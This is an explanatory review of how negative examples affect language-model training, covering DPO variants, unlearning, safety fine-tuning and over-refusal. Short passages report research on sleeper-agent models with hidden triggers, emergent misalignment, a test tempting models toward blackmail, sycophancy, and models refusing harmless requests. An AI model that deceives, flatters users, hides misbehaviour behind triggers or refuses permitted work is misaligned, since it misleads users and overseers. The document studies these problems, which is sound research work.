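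The results of Xiong and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues conflict less than they seem to. Both groups trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and both found that training on successes alone nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, it was slightly ahead on two of three benchmarks. The large losses there appeared only with many attempts, which Xiong and colleagues didn't measure. With such a model, someone who plans to sample a hundred answers and check them all has a much stronger reason to penalise failures than someone who will use the first answer. Zhu and colleagues' other model, Qwen3-4B, is an exception, because GRPO improved its first attempts but training on successes alone didn't.

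Whether failures help depends on how hard the problems are for the model. When the model sometimes solves a problem, its failures provide a useful contrast, and the puzzle experiment suggests that GRPO gains most where successes are rare. Pushing down every answer to a problem it never solves can make the model worse. The same problems can therefore be good training material for one model and bad for another, and their usefulness can change during training. In Chaudhry's runs on mixed puzzles, the share of groups that gave GRPO nothing to learn from grew from under 30% to over 60% as the model came to solve more of the puzzles on every attempt.

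Developers have other ways to keep answers varied, but some work better than others. Looser limits on how far probabilities could rise helped RAFT++. POPO, Xu and Fang's positive-only method, includes an entropy bonus and outscored GRPO on average with eight attempts per problem. But Zhu and colleagues included a small entropy bonus in every run, and models trained only on successes still lost variety. They also point out that such a bonus makes likely tokens less likely and unlikely ones more likely, regardless of whether they make sense. A negative update instead lowers the probability of a token that appeared in a wrong answer and moves most of that probability to alternatives that were already relatively likely.

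## Does learning to avoid harm require examples of harm?

Safety training largely teaches a model what not to do. If someone asks how to make a poison gas from laundry products, many replies would be fine as long as they don't explain how. It therefore seems natural to show the model harmful responses and push it away from them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper from March 2026, argues that alignment research should shift its focus from what people prefer to what they reject.

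### The argument from prohibitions

The argument compares two questions that developers can ask a judge. Answering "Which response is better?" means weighing accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities, and the right balance depends on the user and their purpose. No finite set of comparisons can capture all of that. "What is wrong with this response?" supposedly has answers, such as a false statement or instructions for malware, that a judge can check one at a time and that hold in every context. Each new prohibition rules out some responses without allowing any that were already ruled out. After enough prohibitions, the paper claims, any remaining response is "approximately acceptable". It leaves helpfulness, creativity and tone to preference learning.

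The paper argues against comparisons, which already include a rejected response, and not specifically against positive-only training. It recommends that developers collect responses that are wrong in themselves, not just worse than another response.

A list of prohibitions can be short, but each one covers an unlimited number of texts, and whether it applies often depends on context. "Bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas" is a useful warning to someone cleaning a shirt but a dangerous answer to someone who wants to hurt a flatmate. Prohibitions can also conflict, as when one forbids naming toxic mixtures and another forbids leaving out safety warnings.

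Blank replies are also a problem for the claim about convergence. A blank reply contains no malware and no false statements, so it remains permitted however many prohibitions like these are added to the list. A rule against unhelpful replies would exclude it, but then someone would have to judge what counts as helpful, and the argument was meant to avoid that kind of question.

### Constitutional AI and sycophancy

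One of the paper's main examples is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that relies on written principles, many of them prohibitions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes two stages. In the first, a helpful model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a principle, and revises it, usually several times. Supervised fine-tuning then trains a model on the final revisions. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each prompt, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. A preference model trained on these choices then provides the reward for reinforcement learning.

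The first stage uses only positive examples, and the second uses comparisons of which response is better. The method's success therefore doesn't show that labelled violations work better than comparisons. The method also used human comparisons for helpfulness.

*Via Negativa* claims that Claude, a product of this method, is less sycophantic (less likely to tell users what they want to hear) than models trained mainly on human preferences. It cites *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), but that study found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, including two versions of Claude. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including Anthropic, and all of them gave users more supporting than opposing considerations.

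Sharma and colleagues' findings support one of the paper's premises. In the helpfulness part of Anthropic-HH, agreeing with the user was among the best predictors of which response people chose.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for prohibitions in *C3AI*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a contrastive loss on 11,230 conversations, using Anthropic's principles as a guide. A judge then compared its responses with the original model's, one principle at a time. The tuned model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression but only 25% on putting humanity first. However, the prohibitions were often more specific than the positive goals, and the lowest score, 23%, was for a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. Positively worded principles also had 27% higher odds of matching people's preferred response than negatively worded ones.

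Two of the paper's other examples are also weaker than they look. KTO, a method for learning from unpaired feedback, uses desirable responses as well as undesirable ones. The mathematics models that improved by training only on failures already had good alternatives among their likely answers. The remaining evidence comes from methods that train on harmful or unwanted text.

### Training on harmful text alone

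The simplest such method is gradient ascent, which is SFT with the sign of the gradient reversed. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied it to harmful answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. *Via Negativa* cites their result as matching RLHF's safety with 2% of the compute. The table gives the results for OPT-1.3B on harmful prompts not used in training. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the output.

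| Training | Harmful answers | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 |
| SFT | 38% | 0.81 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 3% | 0.10 |
| Gradient ascent and a fixed refusal | 3% | 0.82 |

Gradient ascent produced fewer harmful answers than RLHF because its answers were mostly blank space or nonsense. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that nothing better is possible without good responses to train on. They also think nonsense is preferable to harmful answers for developers with few resources.

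Even this result needed data on ordinary questions, which a second term in the loss used to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Without that term, the model wrote nonsense in reply to ordinary questions as well as harmful ones. In the last row, Yao and colleagues also trained the model to answer harmful prompts with "I can't assist it." Its output became readable again, and the rate of harmful answers stayed at 3%. The fixed refusal is a positive example, though it takes very little effort to write.

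The training loss was a poor guide to safety. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had risen above 60, so the model was extremely unlikely to repeat them. But it still gave other harmful answers. It stopped giving harmful answers only after about 1,000 batches, when it was producing blank space.

#### Why gradient ascent collapses

Gradient ascent minimises the log-probability of the bad text, which has no lower limit, and the updates don't fade as the model becomes less likely to produce that text. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that a simple network's weights and gradients can grow without bound when it is trained this way. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), plain gradient ascent reduced a model's general usefulness score to 0.000 and its output to noise.

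Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, fixed part of this problem by taking the DPO loss and deleting the chosen response. With $\rho(y)$ defined as for DPO, the loss for one unwanted response and the weight on its negative update are

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+\rho(y)^\beta\big),\qquad W=\frac{2\,\rho(y)^\beta}{1+\rho(y)^\beta}$$

The weight starts at 1, as in gradient ascent, and shrinks as the response becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$, if training halves the probability of each token in a 100-token response, the weight falls to about 0.002. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and the method becomes gradient ascent.

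Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a logistic regression model, gradient ascent moves away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) moves in proportion to the logarithm of that number, so it drifts much more slowly but doesn't stop.

In the squeezing example, three plain negative updates on the dryer advice cut the probability of the blotting advice to 0.022 and raised that of bleach to 0.895. Three NPO steps with $\beta=1$ left the two probabilities at 0.052 and 0.780. NPO limits the damage, but it provides no more information than gradient ascent about which answer should replace the dryer advice.

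#### What NPO achieves

NPO was designed for unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Zhang and colleagues tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 authors. They trained a Llama 2 model that had learned all the biographies to forget some of them, then compared it with a model that had never seen the biographies to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with SFT on the remaining biographies passed the test for forgetting while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

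The SFT term also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts. The resulting model gave fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors. Such answers suit the benchmark, but a fluent false answer about which cleaning products are safe to mix could injure someone.

Later work is less favourable to NPO. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that NPO, like gradient ascent, causes models to lose ability and to answer "I don't know" when they shouldn't. Training with PMPO on rejected responses alone was also stable only when the model was tied strongly enough to the reference model.

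### Human negatives with self-generated positives

*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) introduces Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), which keeps the human-labelled harmful responses but replaces the chosen ones. It replaces them because many chosen responses in safety datasets are themselves toxic, and DPO raises their probability. The chosen and rejected responses also differ little in harmlessness.

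Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative-Prompt-Driven Alignment for Generative Language Model*, found similarly small differences in Anthropic-HH, where a reward model scored the two responses more than one point apart in only about 25% of pairs. They concluded that the data lacked clearly bad responses, so they prompted the model to be harmful and penalised what it wrote.

D2O instead looks for better positives. The model writes $K$ responses to each prompt, with instructions to behave morally, and these serve as anchors that stop it from collapsing. In the version Duan and colleagues tested, with the original model as the reference throughout, the loss for one harmful response $y_l$ is

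$$\ell_{\text{D2O}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\rho(y_i)-\alpha\log\rho(y_l)\right)$$

The D2O experiments used 11 anchors and set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.1. With one anchor, D2O would be DPO with a self-generated response in the chosen position. Averaging over several anchors reduces the effect of a single harmful one. D2O needs no human-labelled positives, but its loss still raises the likelihood of some responses, so it isn't negative-only training.

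Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on about 14,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward models scored harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better). MMLU tests general knowledge. All rejected responses in the table are human-labelled.

| Training | Positive responses | Rejected responses | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.36 | −11.86 | 38.6 |
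| SFT | Human-labelled | None | −0.35 | −12.18 | 33.2 |
| SFT | Self-generated | None | −1.44 | −13.53 | 27.0 |
| Gradient ascent | None | Yes | 1.21 | −12.01 | 38.6 |
| D2O without anchors | None | Yes | −0.91 | −13.49 | – |
| DPO | Human-labelled | Yes | −1.02 | −13.39 | 38.6 |
| DPO | Self-generated | Yes | −2.97 | −11.88 | 38.6 |
| D2O | Self-generated | Yes | −4.27 | −13.17 | 38.7 |

The results with self-generated positives are good evidence that negative updates help in safety training. SFT on these responses reduced harmfulness to −1.44 but badly damaged general knowledge. Adding the rejected responses reduced harmfulness further, to −2.97 with DPO and −4.27 with D2O, and left general knowledge intact. The harmfulness scorer was trained on the same family of safety data, which may favour some methods. However, human raters also judged D2O safer than both the original model and DPO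 on the full dataset.

Without good anchors, training on the rejected responses reduced harm only slightly. When Duan and colleagues dropped the moral instructions, harmfulness fell from 1.36 to 1.09. D2O also made Alpaca less helpful. With higher-quality anchors checked by GPT-4o, Phi-3-mini's harmfulness hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while its helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Better anchors mainly made the model's answers more useful once training on the rejected responses had removed most of the harm.

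### Safety from good examples

Safety training on positive examples alone can be very effective. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts after training on SFT data that contained about 5% refusals. The supervised stage of Constitutional AI also made the initial model significantly less harmful, although Bai and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning stage improved it further.

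SFT reduced harm much less in Yao and colleagues' experiment, where 38% of answers remained harmful. They used the dataset in which Duan and colleagues found toxic chosen responses, so the quality of the demonstrations may explain part of the difference.

Demonstrations can also fail to improve behavior in situations they don't cover. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in a safety test improved its score on that test but not on separate measures of misalignment. Such training is risky because it leaves most of the misalignment in place and makes it harder to detect.

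Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training on reasons worked better than training on good responses alone in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail. Training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. A dataset of 3 million tokens, in which an assistant advises users facing ethical dilemmas, worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test.

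Anthropic also trained on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The combination reduced misaligned behaviour by more than a factor of three, according to passages quoted on skybrian-links. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on similar documents before fine-tuning and found that two models could learn different values from identical demonstrations, depending on which written specification the documents discussed.

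Training on a document that explains why blackmail is wrong teaches the model about a harm, even though it only raises the likelihood of the document's text. Such training can therefore provide some of the information that rejected responses provide, without penalising any response. But the reported comparisons don't include a version that also penalised bad responses, so they don't show whether doing so would have helped further.

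### Emergent Alignment

Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, reports a case in which positive examples weren't enough. In earlier work, Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad task could make it behave unethically in unrelated conversations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Kolář fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a similar code-hacking task and tried to prevent the side effect with the loss

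$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

The SFT term teaches the hacking task. For the DPO term, a frozen copy of the model checks the trained model's answers against a short ethical standard, such as Asimov's three laws of robotics. Each answer that fails becomes a rejected response, and a newly written ethical answer becomes the chosen one. (The paper's formula for the DPO term lacks its minus sign, presumably by mistake.)

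A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored answers to 24 harmless questions. Over five runs, the average alignment score was 91 with the DPO term and 85 without any protection. Performance on the hacking task was almost the same. Kolář's version of Constitutional AI scored 87, and steering the model's internal representations scored 90, only one point below DPO.

Kolář calls the negative examples critical because attempts to steer the model with SFT alone "were not successful", but reports no scores for those attempts and doesn't say whether they used the same ethical answers as the DPO runs. The reported failure is useful evidence, but much weaker than Duan and colleagues' table. The judge also gave 85 or 90 to some answers that looked fine to a human reader, so a six-point gap is hard to interpret.

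Kolář tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave only after a trigger. The ethical check found nothing wrong until the trigger appeared, so training couldn't correct the behaviour before then. Any method that learns from the model's own bad responses has this limit, because it can't penalise a response the model hasn't yet given.

### Refusing too much

A model can also become safer by refusing harmless requests, such as a question about killing mould on a shirt. Contrastive training can encourage such refusals if judges reward them. In Anthropic's work before Constitutional AI, crowdworkers preferred evasive replies to harmful prompts, and the resulting assistant often refused controversial questions.

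Positive-only training can also make a model refuse too readily if it includes many refusals. To counter this, developers can mix in ordinary answers to harmless questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes an SFT loss that gives refusals a weight of $\alpha$ and ordinary answers a weight of $1-\alpha$. A larger $\alpha$ puts more emphasis on safety but may make the model less useful.

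Adding DPO after SFT sometimes helps. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), it reduced the false refusal rate in Hausa to 11%, close to the original model's, while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But judges rated 94–95% of the refusals as low quality, although SFT alone had made refusals more fluent. DPO rewarded the model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer, without comparing their fluency in Hausa. Kyrychenko and colleagues' contrastive training also reduced exaggerated caution, from 0.56 to 0.42, and made the model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

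Other results show the opposite. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an over-refusal score of 0.69 after safety training with DPO, compared with 0.50 for a method that steers internal representations. Later fine-tuning on harmless data reduced the DPO-trained model's over-refusal score to 0.32, but its score on school maths problems fell from 0.63 to 0.37.

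The source of the chosen refusal appears to matter. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) found that DPO made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities when the chosen response was a human-written refusal, to which the model assigned low probability. These side effects didn't appear when the model wrote the refusal itself with help from a system prompt. D2O uses much the same approach for its anchors.

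DPO can also make a model refuse too little, both with pairs of similar responses, as in Razin and colleagues' experiments, and with ordinary preference data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) ran DPO on comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that refusals of harmful prompts fell by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The drop was 6.8 points for models trained on safety-related text in the last part of pretraining. That text gave some protection without any negative update, although models trained with and without it ended up close together when the DPO learning rate was lower.

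## Can a model learn from bad responses without the damage?

The simplest way to limit the harm from a rejected response is to give it less weight. With a weight of $w$, the DPO loss for one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-w\log\rho(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

Setting $w=1$ gives DPO, and $w=0$ uses only the chosen response. In the earlier example where DPO made both responses less likely, the squared gradient lengths were 4 for the chosen response and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product was 5. One step changes the chosen response's log-probability by $4-5w$ and the rejected one's by $5-9w$, so any weight between 0.56 and 0.80 makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. When both log-ratios fall by equal amounts, the DPO loss stays the same, but with a weight below one, the loss increases.

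A different pair would need a different weight, though, and the best weight may change during a run, as Wang and colleagues' controlled DPO suggests. A constant weight also keeps pushing down the rejected response's probability after it is already very low. Researchers have therefore proposed many refinements. Some bound or shrink the negative update more selectively, and others turn bad responses into something the model can imitate. Few researchers check whether a smaller constant weight would work as well.

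### Protecting the chosen response

An early fix adds to the DPO loss the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by $\alpha$. The chosen response's gradient is then weighted by $\beta\,\sigma(-u)+\alpha$, while the rejected response's weight stays at $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$. With the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, these weights start at 1.05 and 0.05. The method is then close to plain SFT, with a negative update about a twentieth as strong as the positive one.

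DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference model. It subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(u-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

While the penalty is active, it multiplies the positive half of the update by $1+\lambda$. In the example pair with $\lambda=1$, an ordinary step changes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by −1 and −4, and a step with the penalty changes them by +3 and +1. After three ordinary steps and one penalised step, the chosen response's log-probability is unchanged and the rejected one's is 11 lower. DPO-Positive therefore stops the chosen response's log-probability from falling but does little to raise it.

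Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, limit what training can gain from the rejected response. Their Bounded-DPO replaces the model's probability for that response with a mixture of the model's and the reference model's. In the notation used here, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\big(\lambda\rho(y_l)+1-\lambda\big)\big]\Big)$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the second logarithm can't go below $\log 0.5$, even if the rejected response's probability falls to zero. To reduce the loss further, training has to raise the chosen response's probability. For a single pair, a loss below its starting value requires $\rho(y_w)$ to be larger than $\lambda\rho(y_l)+1-\lambda$, so the chosen response keeps at least half its initial probability. With many pairs the guarantee is weaker, since the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

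Cho and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen 2.5 models, with one run per setting. They trained the models on UltraFeedback for the IFEval tests and on a reasoning dataset for the GSM8K tests.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

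Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but IFEval has only 541 prompts, so equally good models can easily differ by a point or two. The differences between methods were clearer when Cho and colleagues trained the small model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely. Adding the SFT term pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1, so the model was memorising them. Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive raised that probability moderately and stayed close to the reference model.

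Of the values tested for $\lambda$, 0.5 worked best. It makes the negative update half as strong as DPO's at the start, and the update then fades quickly. By the time each token of a 100-token response has lost 5% of its probability, the update is under 1% of DPO's. If Bounded-DPO is really better, a brief and gentle push away from each rejected response may be all that is useful. The paper's tables don't include $\lambda=0$, which would remove the push entirely, or DPO with a constant smaller weight.

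### Asking whether the chosen response is good

All these methods assume that the chosen response should become more likely. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues pointed out, this is wrong when the model already writes better answers. Their Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) has one loss for each situation:

$$\ell_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)$$

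$$\ell_{\text{down}}=\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)\big)-\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. The slope of the sigmoid is steepest at zero, so each push slowly fades as the response moves away from its starting probability. With $\beta=0.1$, APO-zero's push on the rejected response halves only when each token of a 100-token response has lost about 16% of its probability.

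D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four sets of pairs for the same 32,000 prompts. The table shows the change in the model's score on the August 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers, averaged over 18 checkpoints from each run.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
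| Other models', judged better | Other models', judged worse | 0.42 | 2.85 | 1.26 | 3.52 |
| The model's own, judged better | The model's own, judged worse | 2.55 | 2.71 | 2.19 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision of the rejected response | The model's own | 0.92 | 2.77 | 4.39 | −3.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | The model's own | 2.73 | −4.40 | −12.02 | 0.16 |

The first and third rows fit the theory. In the first, weaker models wrote most of the chosen responses, and APO-down worked best. In the third, the chosen responses were revisions that were better than the model's own answers, and APO-zero worked best. The choice between the two methods matters, because APO-down made the model worse when it trained on the revisions.

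In the last row, every contrastive loss did worse than SFT, so it was better to drop the rejected responses. They came from the same model as in the row above, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred responses from scratch instead of revising the rejected ones, so the pairs also differed in style and structure. Making the negative update gentler doesn't correct for those differences.

### The missing part of the DPO loss

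Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the fall of the chosen response to a missing penalty. For a single pair, their decomposition of the DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(u)=-\frac{u}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)\big]$$

The first term makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with constant force. The second penalises any difference between the two log-ratios, whichever response won, and so stops the first term from pushing them apart forever. But it compares the two labelled responses only with each other, so it can't stop both from becoming less likely.

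In principle, the second term should cover every pair of possible responses. Guo and colleagues approximate this by treating all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled ones. That probability is nearly one both before and after training, so its log-ratio is about zero. Comparing a labelled response with the hyper response therefore penalises any large change in the labelled response's own probability.

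This also lets the method, PRO, learn from single responses. Write $z=\beta\log\rho(y)$, and let $s$ be ½ for a good response and −½ for a bad one. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{PRO}}=-s\,z+\frac{\alpha}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)\big]$$

If each response can move independently, training stops where $\sigma(z)=\tfrac12+s/\alpha$. A bad response therefore has a definite stopping point whenever $\alpha$ is above 1.

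#### One good response for every hundred bad ones

To test the method on very unbalanced data, Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the good responses in Anthropic-HH and trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on the rest. A judge model compared the Pythia model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. With the usual setting, $\alpha=2.5$, the Pythia model won 5.6% of comparisons and often repeated meaningless tokens. Its win rate rose to 35.2% at $\alpha=10$ and 57.2% at $\alpha=17.5$, above the 53.4% they got from the full dataset. KTO, the comparison method, won 22.6%.

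The best setting allows much less suppression. With $\beta=0.003$, which Guo and colleagues had found best on the full data, the stopping point for a bad 100-token response leaves each token with about 6% of its original probability at $\alpha=2.5$ and about 68% at $\alpha=17.5$. Since the stopping point depends only on $s/\alpha$, this increase in $\alpha$ is equivalent to making every label seven times weaker. When they instead discarded 99% of the bad responses, the usual setting already gave 48.9%, and the best one raised that only to 50.6%.

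The test doesn't show that a model can learn mainly from bad examples. Guo and colleagues multiplied the loss on each good response so that good and bad responses had equal total weight. They had also first run SFT on the chosen responses in Anthropic-HH, so the model had learned from the good examples they later discarded.

### Reusing old failures

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem in a sharper form, because training may use the same failed answer many times. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, work out where such training ends up. Let $m_+$ be the distribution of responses among the successes, $m_-$ the distribution among the failures, and $\kappa$ the total weight of the negative updates divided by that of the positive ones. If each response has its own logit and $\kappa$ is below 1, the model settles at

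$$\pi=m_++\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}\,(m_+-m_-)$$

provided that every probability in the result is positive.

Suppose an unreliable judge labels answers to the wine question. The accepted answers are 50% blotting, 30% white wine and 20% bleach, and the rejected ones are 10%, 20% and 70%. Training on accepted answers alone leaves bleach at 20%. With $\kappa=0.25$, the model settles at 63% blotting, 33% white wine and 3% bleach. But if $\kappa$ is above 0.29, the formula gives bleach a negative probability, so training keeps lowering bleach's probability and never settles.

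Asymmetric REINFORCE, which Arnal and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduces $\kappa$ by lowering the baseline. If half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.5 gives $\kappa=1$, where the formula breaks down, while a baseline of 0.2 gives $\kappa=0.25$.

However, a smaller constant weight doesn't always give training a stopping point. If a response appears only among the failures, its logit falls forever at any positive $\kappa$. This applies to most long failed answers, because the exact text rarely appears twice. Lowering the weight slows the decline, and developers may stop training before the decline does harm.

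Le Roux and colleagues' tapered REINFORCE reduces a failure's weight as the response becomes less likely. The weight is the response's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, capped at one. Successes keep a weight of one. The table compares the strength of several negative updates as a response becomes less likely. It leaves out DPO's shared weight, which shrinks slowly, and assumes that the reference model generated the response.

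| Probability compared with the start | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with a constant weight of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| APO-zero, $\beta=0.1$, relative to its start | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Tapered REINFORCE | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If each token in a 100-token response loses only 4.5% of its probability, the whole response falls to about 1% of its original probability, which is the last column of the table. Bounded-DPO and tapered REINFORCE therefore stop penalising long responses very early.

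#### Why the push doesn't fade by itself

Unlike positive updates, repeated negative updates don't weaken as they succeed. Huo and colleagues prove this for two kinds of model. In the first, a robot chooses an angle from a bell curve, and training moves the centre of the curve away from a bad angle. Each step moves the centre in proportion to its distance from the bad angle, so the distance grows by the same factor every time. If that factor is 1.1, the distance is 117 times larger after 50 steps.

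Language models belong to the second kind, where the push is limited in size, as in the squeezing example, but never fades. The response's probability therefore falls exponentially.

Their remedy, DRPO, leaves a negative update unchanged until the response becomes too remote. Remoteness, $D$, is the negative log-probability, which for language models they average over tokens. The weight is

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\tfrac{D-\tau}{c}\big)\Big)$$

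where $\tau$ is the threshold and $\lambda/c$ sets how fast the weight falls beyond it. In their theoretical model, the response's probability then shrinks as a power of the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential decay but still has no end.

In a simulated task with a bell-curve policy, Huo and colleagues found that training still collapsed when they removed the negative updates on nearby actions. Removing or capping the negative updates on distant actions prevented the collapse, but so did a control that shrank every negative update by the same factor.

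They compared the same options on a language model with half a billion parameters, which had to combine four numbers to reach a target. Training used a fixed bank of correct and incorrect answers. Pass@8 was 14.0% with successes alone, 14.2% with a constant smaller weight on failures, and 15.7% with DRPO. Two methods that reduced the weight more gently with remoteness scored 13.6% and 14.5%. Asymmetric REINFORCE and a variant of tapered REINFORCE both reached 14.4%. Only DRPO's exponential taper clearly improved on ignoring the failures, and its 1.7-point lead comes from two runs at the best settings found in a development sweep. DPO, which started from a different checkpoint, scored 8.5%, and a third of its answers weren't valid expressions.

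### Penalising only some of the tokens

*GAW-PO* includes the most direct test of a constant weight. For each rejected token, the method computes the gradient that would make the token more likely and takes its inner product with two others: the gradient for the chosen response in the same pair, and the average gradient for all chosen responses. The larger of the two products is the token's score, $s_t$. A high score means that penalising the token would also work against good responses. The token's weight is

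$$w_t=\sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. In one rejected answer about chemistry, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, more than the 40 needed for a training run.

The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after SFT and about 209,000 of its preference pairs. In the main comparison, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks, against 41.02 for DPO, but its learning rate was five times higher than DPO's. In a separate test with equal learning rates, the two methods behaved similarly at large values of $\beta$. When $\beta$ fell below 0.02, DPO's score dropped sharply, while GAW-PO's kept improving.

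At the lowest value, $\beta=0.002$, DPO lost almost all its ability. The weights made a large difference there, even when they carried no information about the tokens:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average, 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From the gradients | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

The constant in the second row is the average of the learned weights. Roughly halving the negative update was therefore enough to prevent the collapse, and the resulting model scored well above the 41.02 in the main comparison. Choosing the tokens carefully added another 2.1 points.

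More than half of those 2.1 points come from HumanEval+, and scores on that benchmark were unstable. GAW-PO scored 63.01 when it grouped the chosen gradients into two clusters and 75.63 when it used four. Without HumanEval+, the learned weights lead the constant weight by about one point. They probably help, particularly with code, where a wrong program can share most of its text with a correct one. On the maths benchmarks, the constant weight did about as well.

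### Turning bad responses into positive targets

Another way to avoid the damage is to give the model something to imitate. The oldest version of this idea, conditional training, labels each response "good" or "bad" and uses ordinary SFT on both kinds. The model learns to write the blotting advice after the word "good" and the dryer advice after the word "bad". Developers then add "good" to every user's prompt.

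A model can be trained on both good and bad responses, each preceded by the word "good" or "bad", and then prompted with "good". With unlimited data, this gives the same answers as SFT on the good responses alone, because only good responses follow the word "good" in training. The bad responses can help only indirectly, for example by teaching the model what separates the two groups. The model also learns to write bad answers on request, which is a risk if those answers are dangerous.

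#### Corrections

A bad response can also be used to create good training examples. nSFT, a method for models that handle images, has a language model find the mistakes in a rejected response and write questions and answers that correct them. SFT then trains the image model on this new text. For example, if a rejected response recommends using the dryer on a stain, the correction can explain that heat sets the stain, which a good answer about blotting may never mention.

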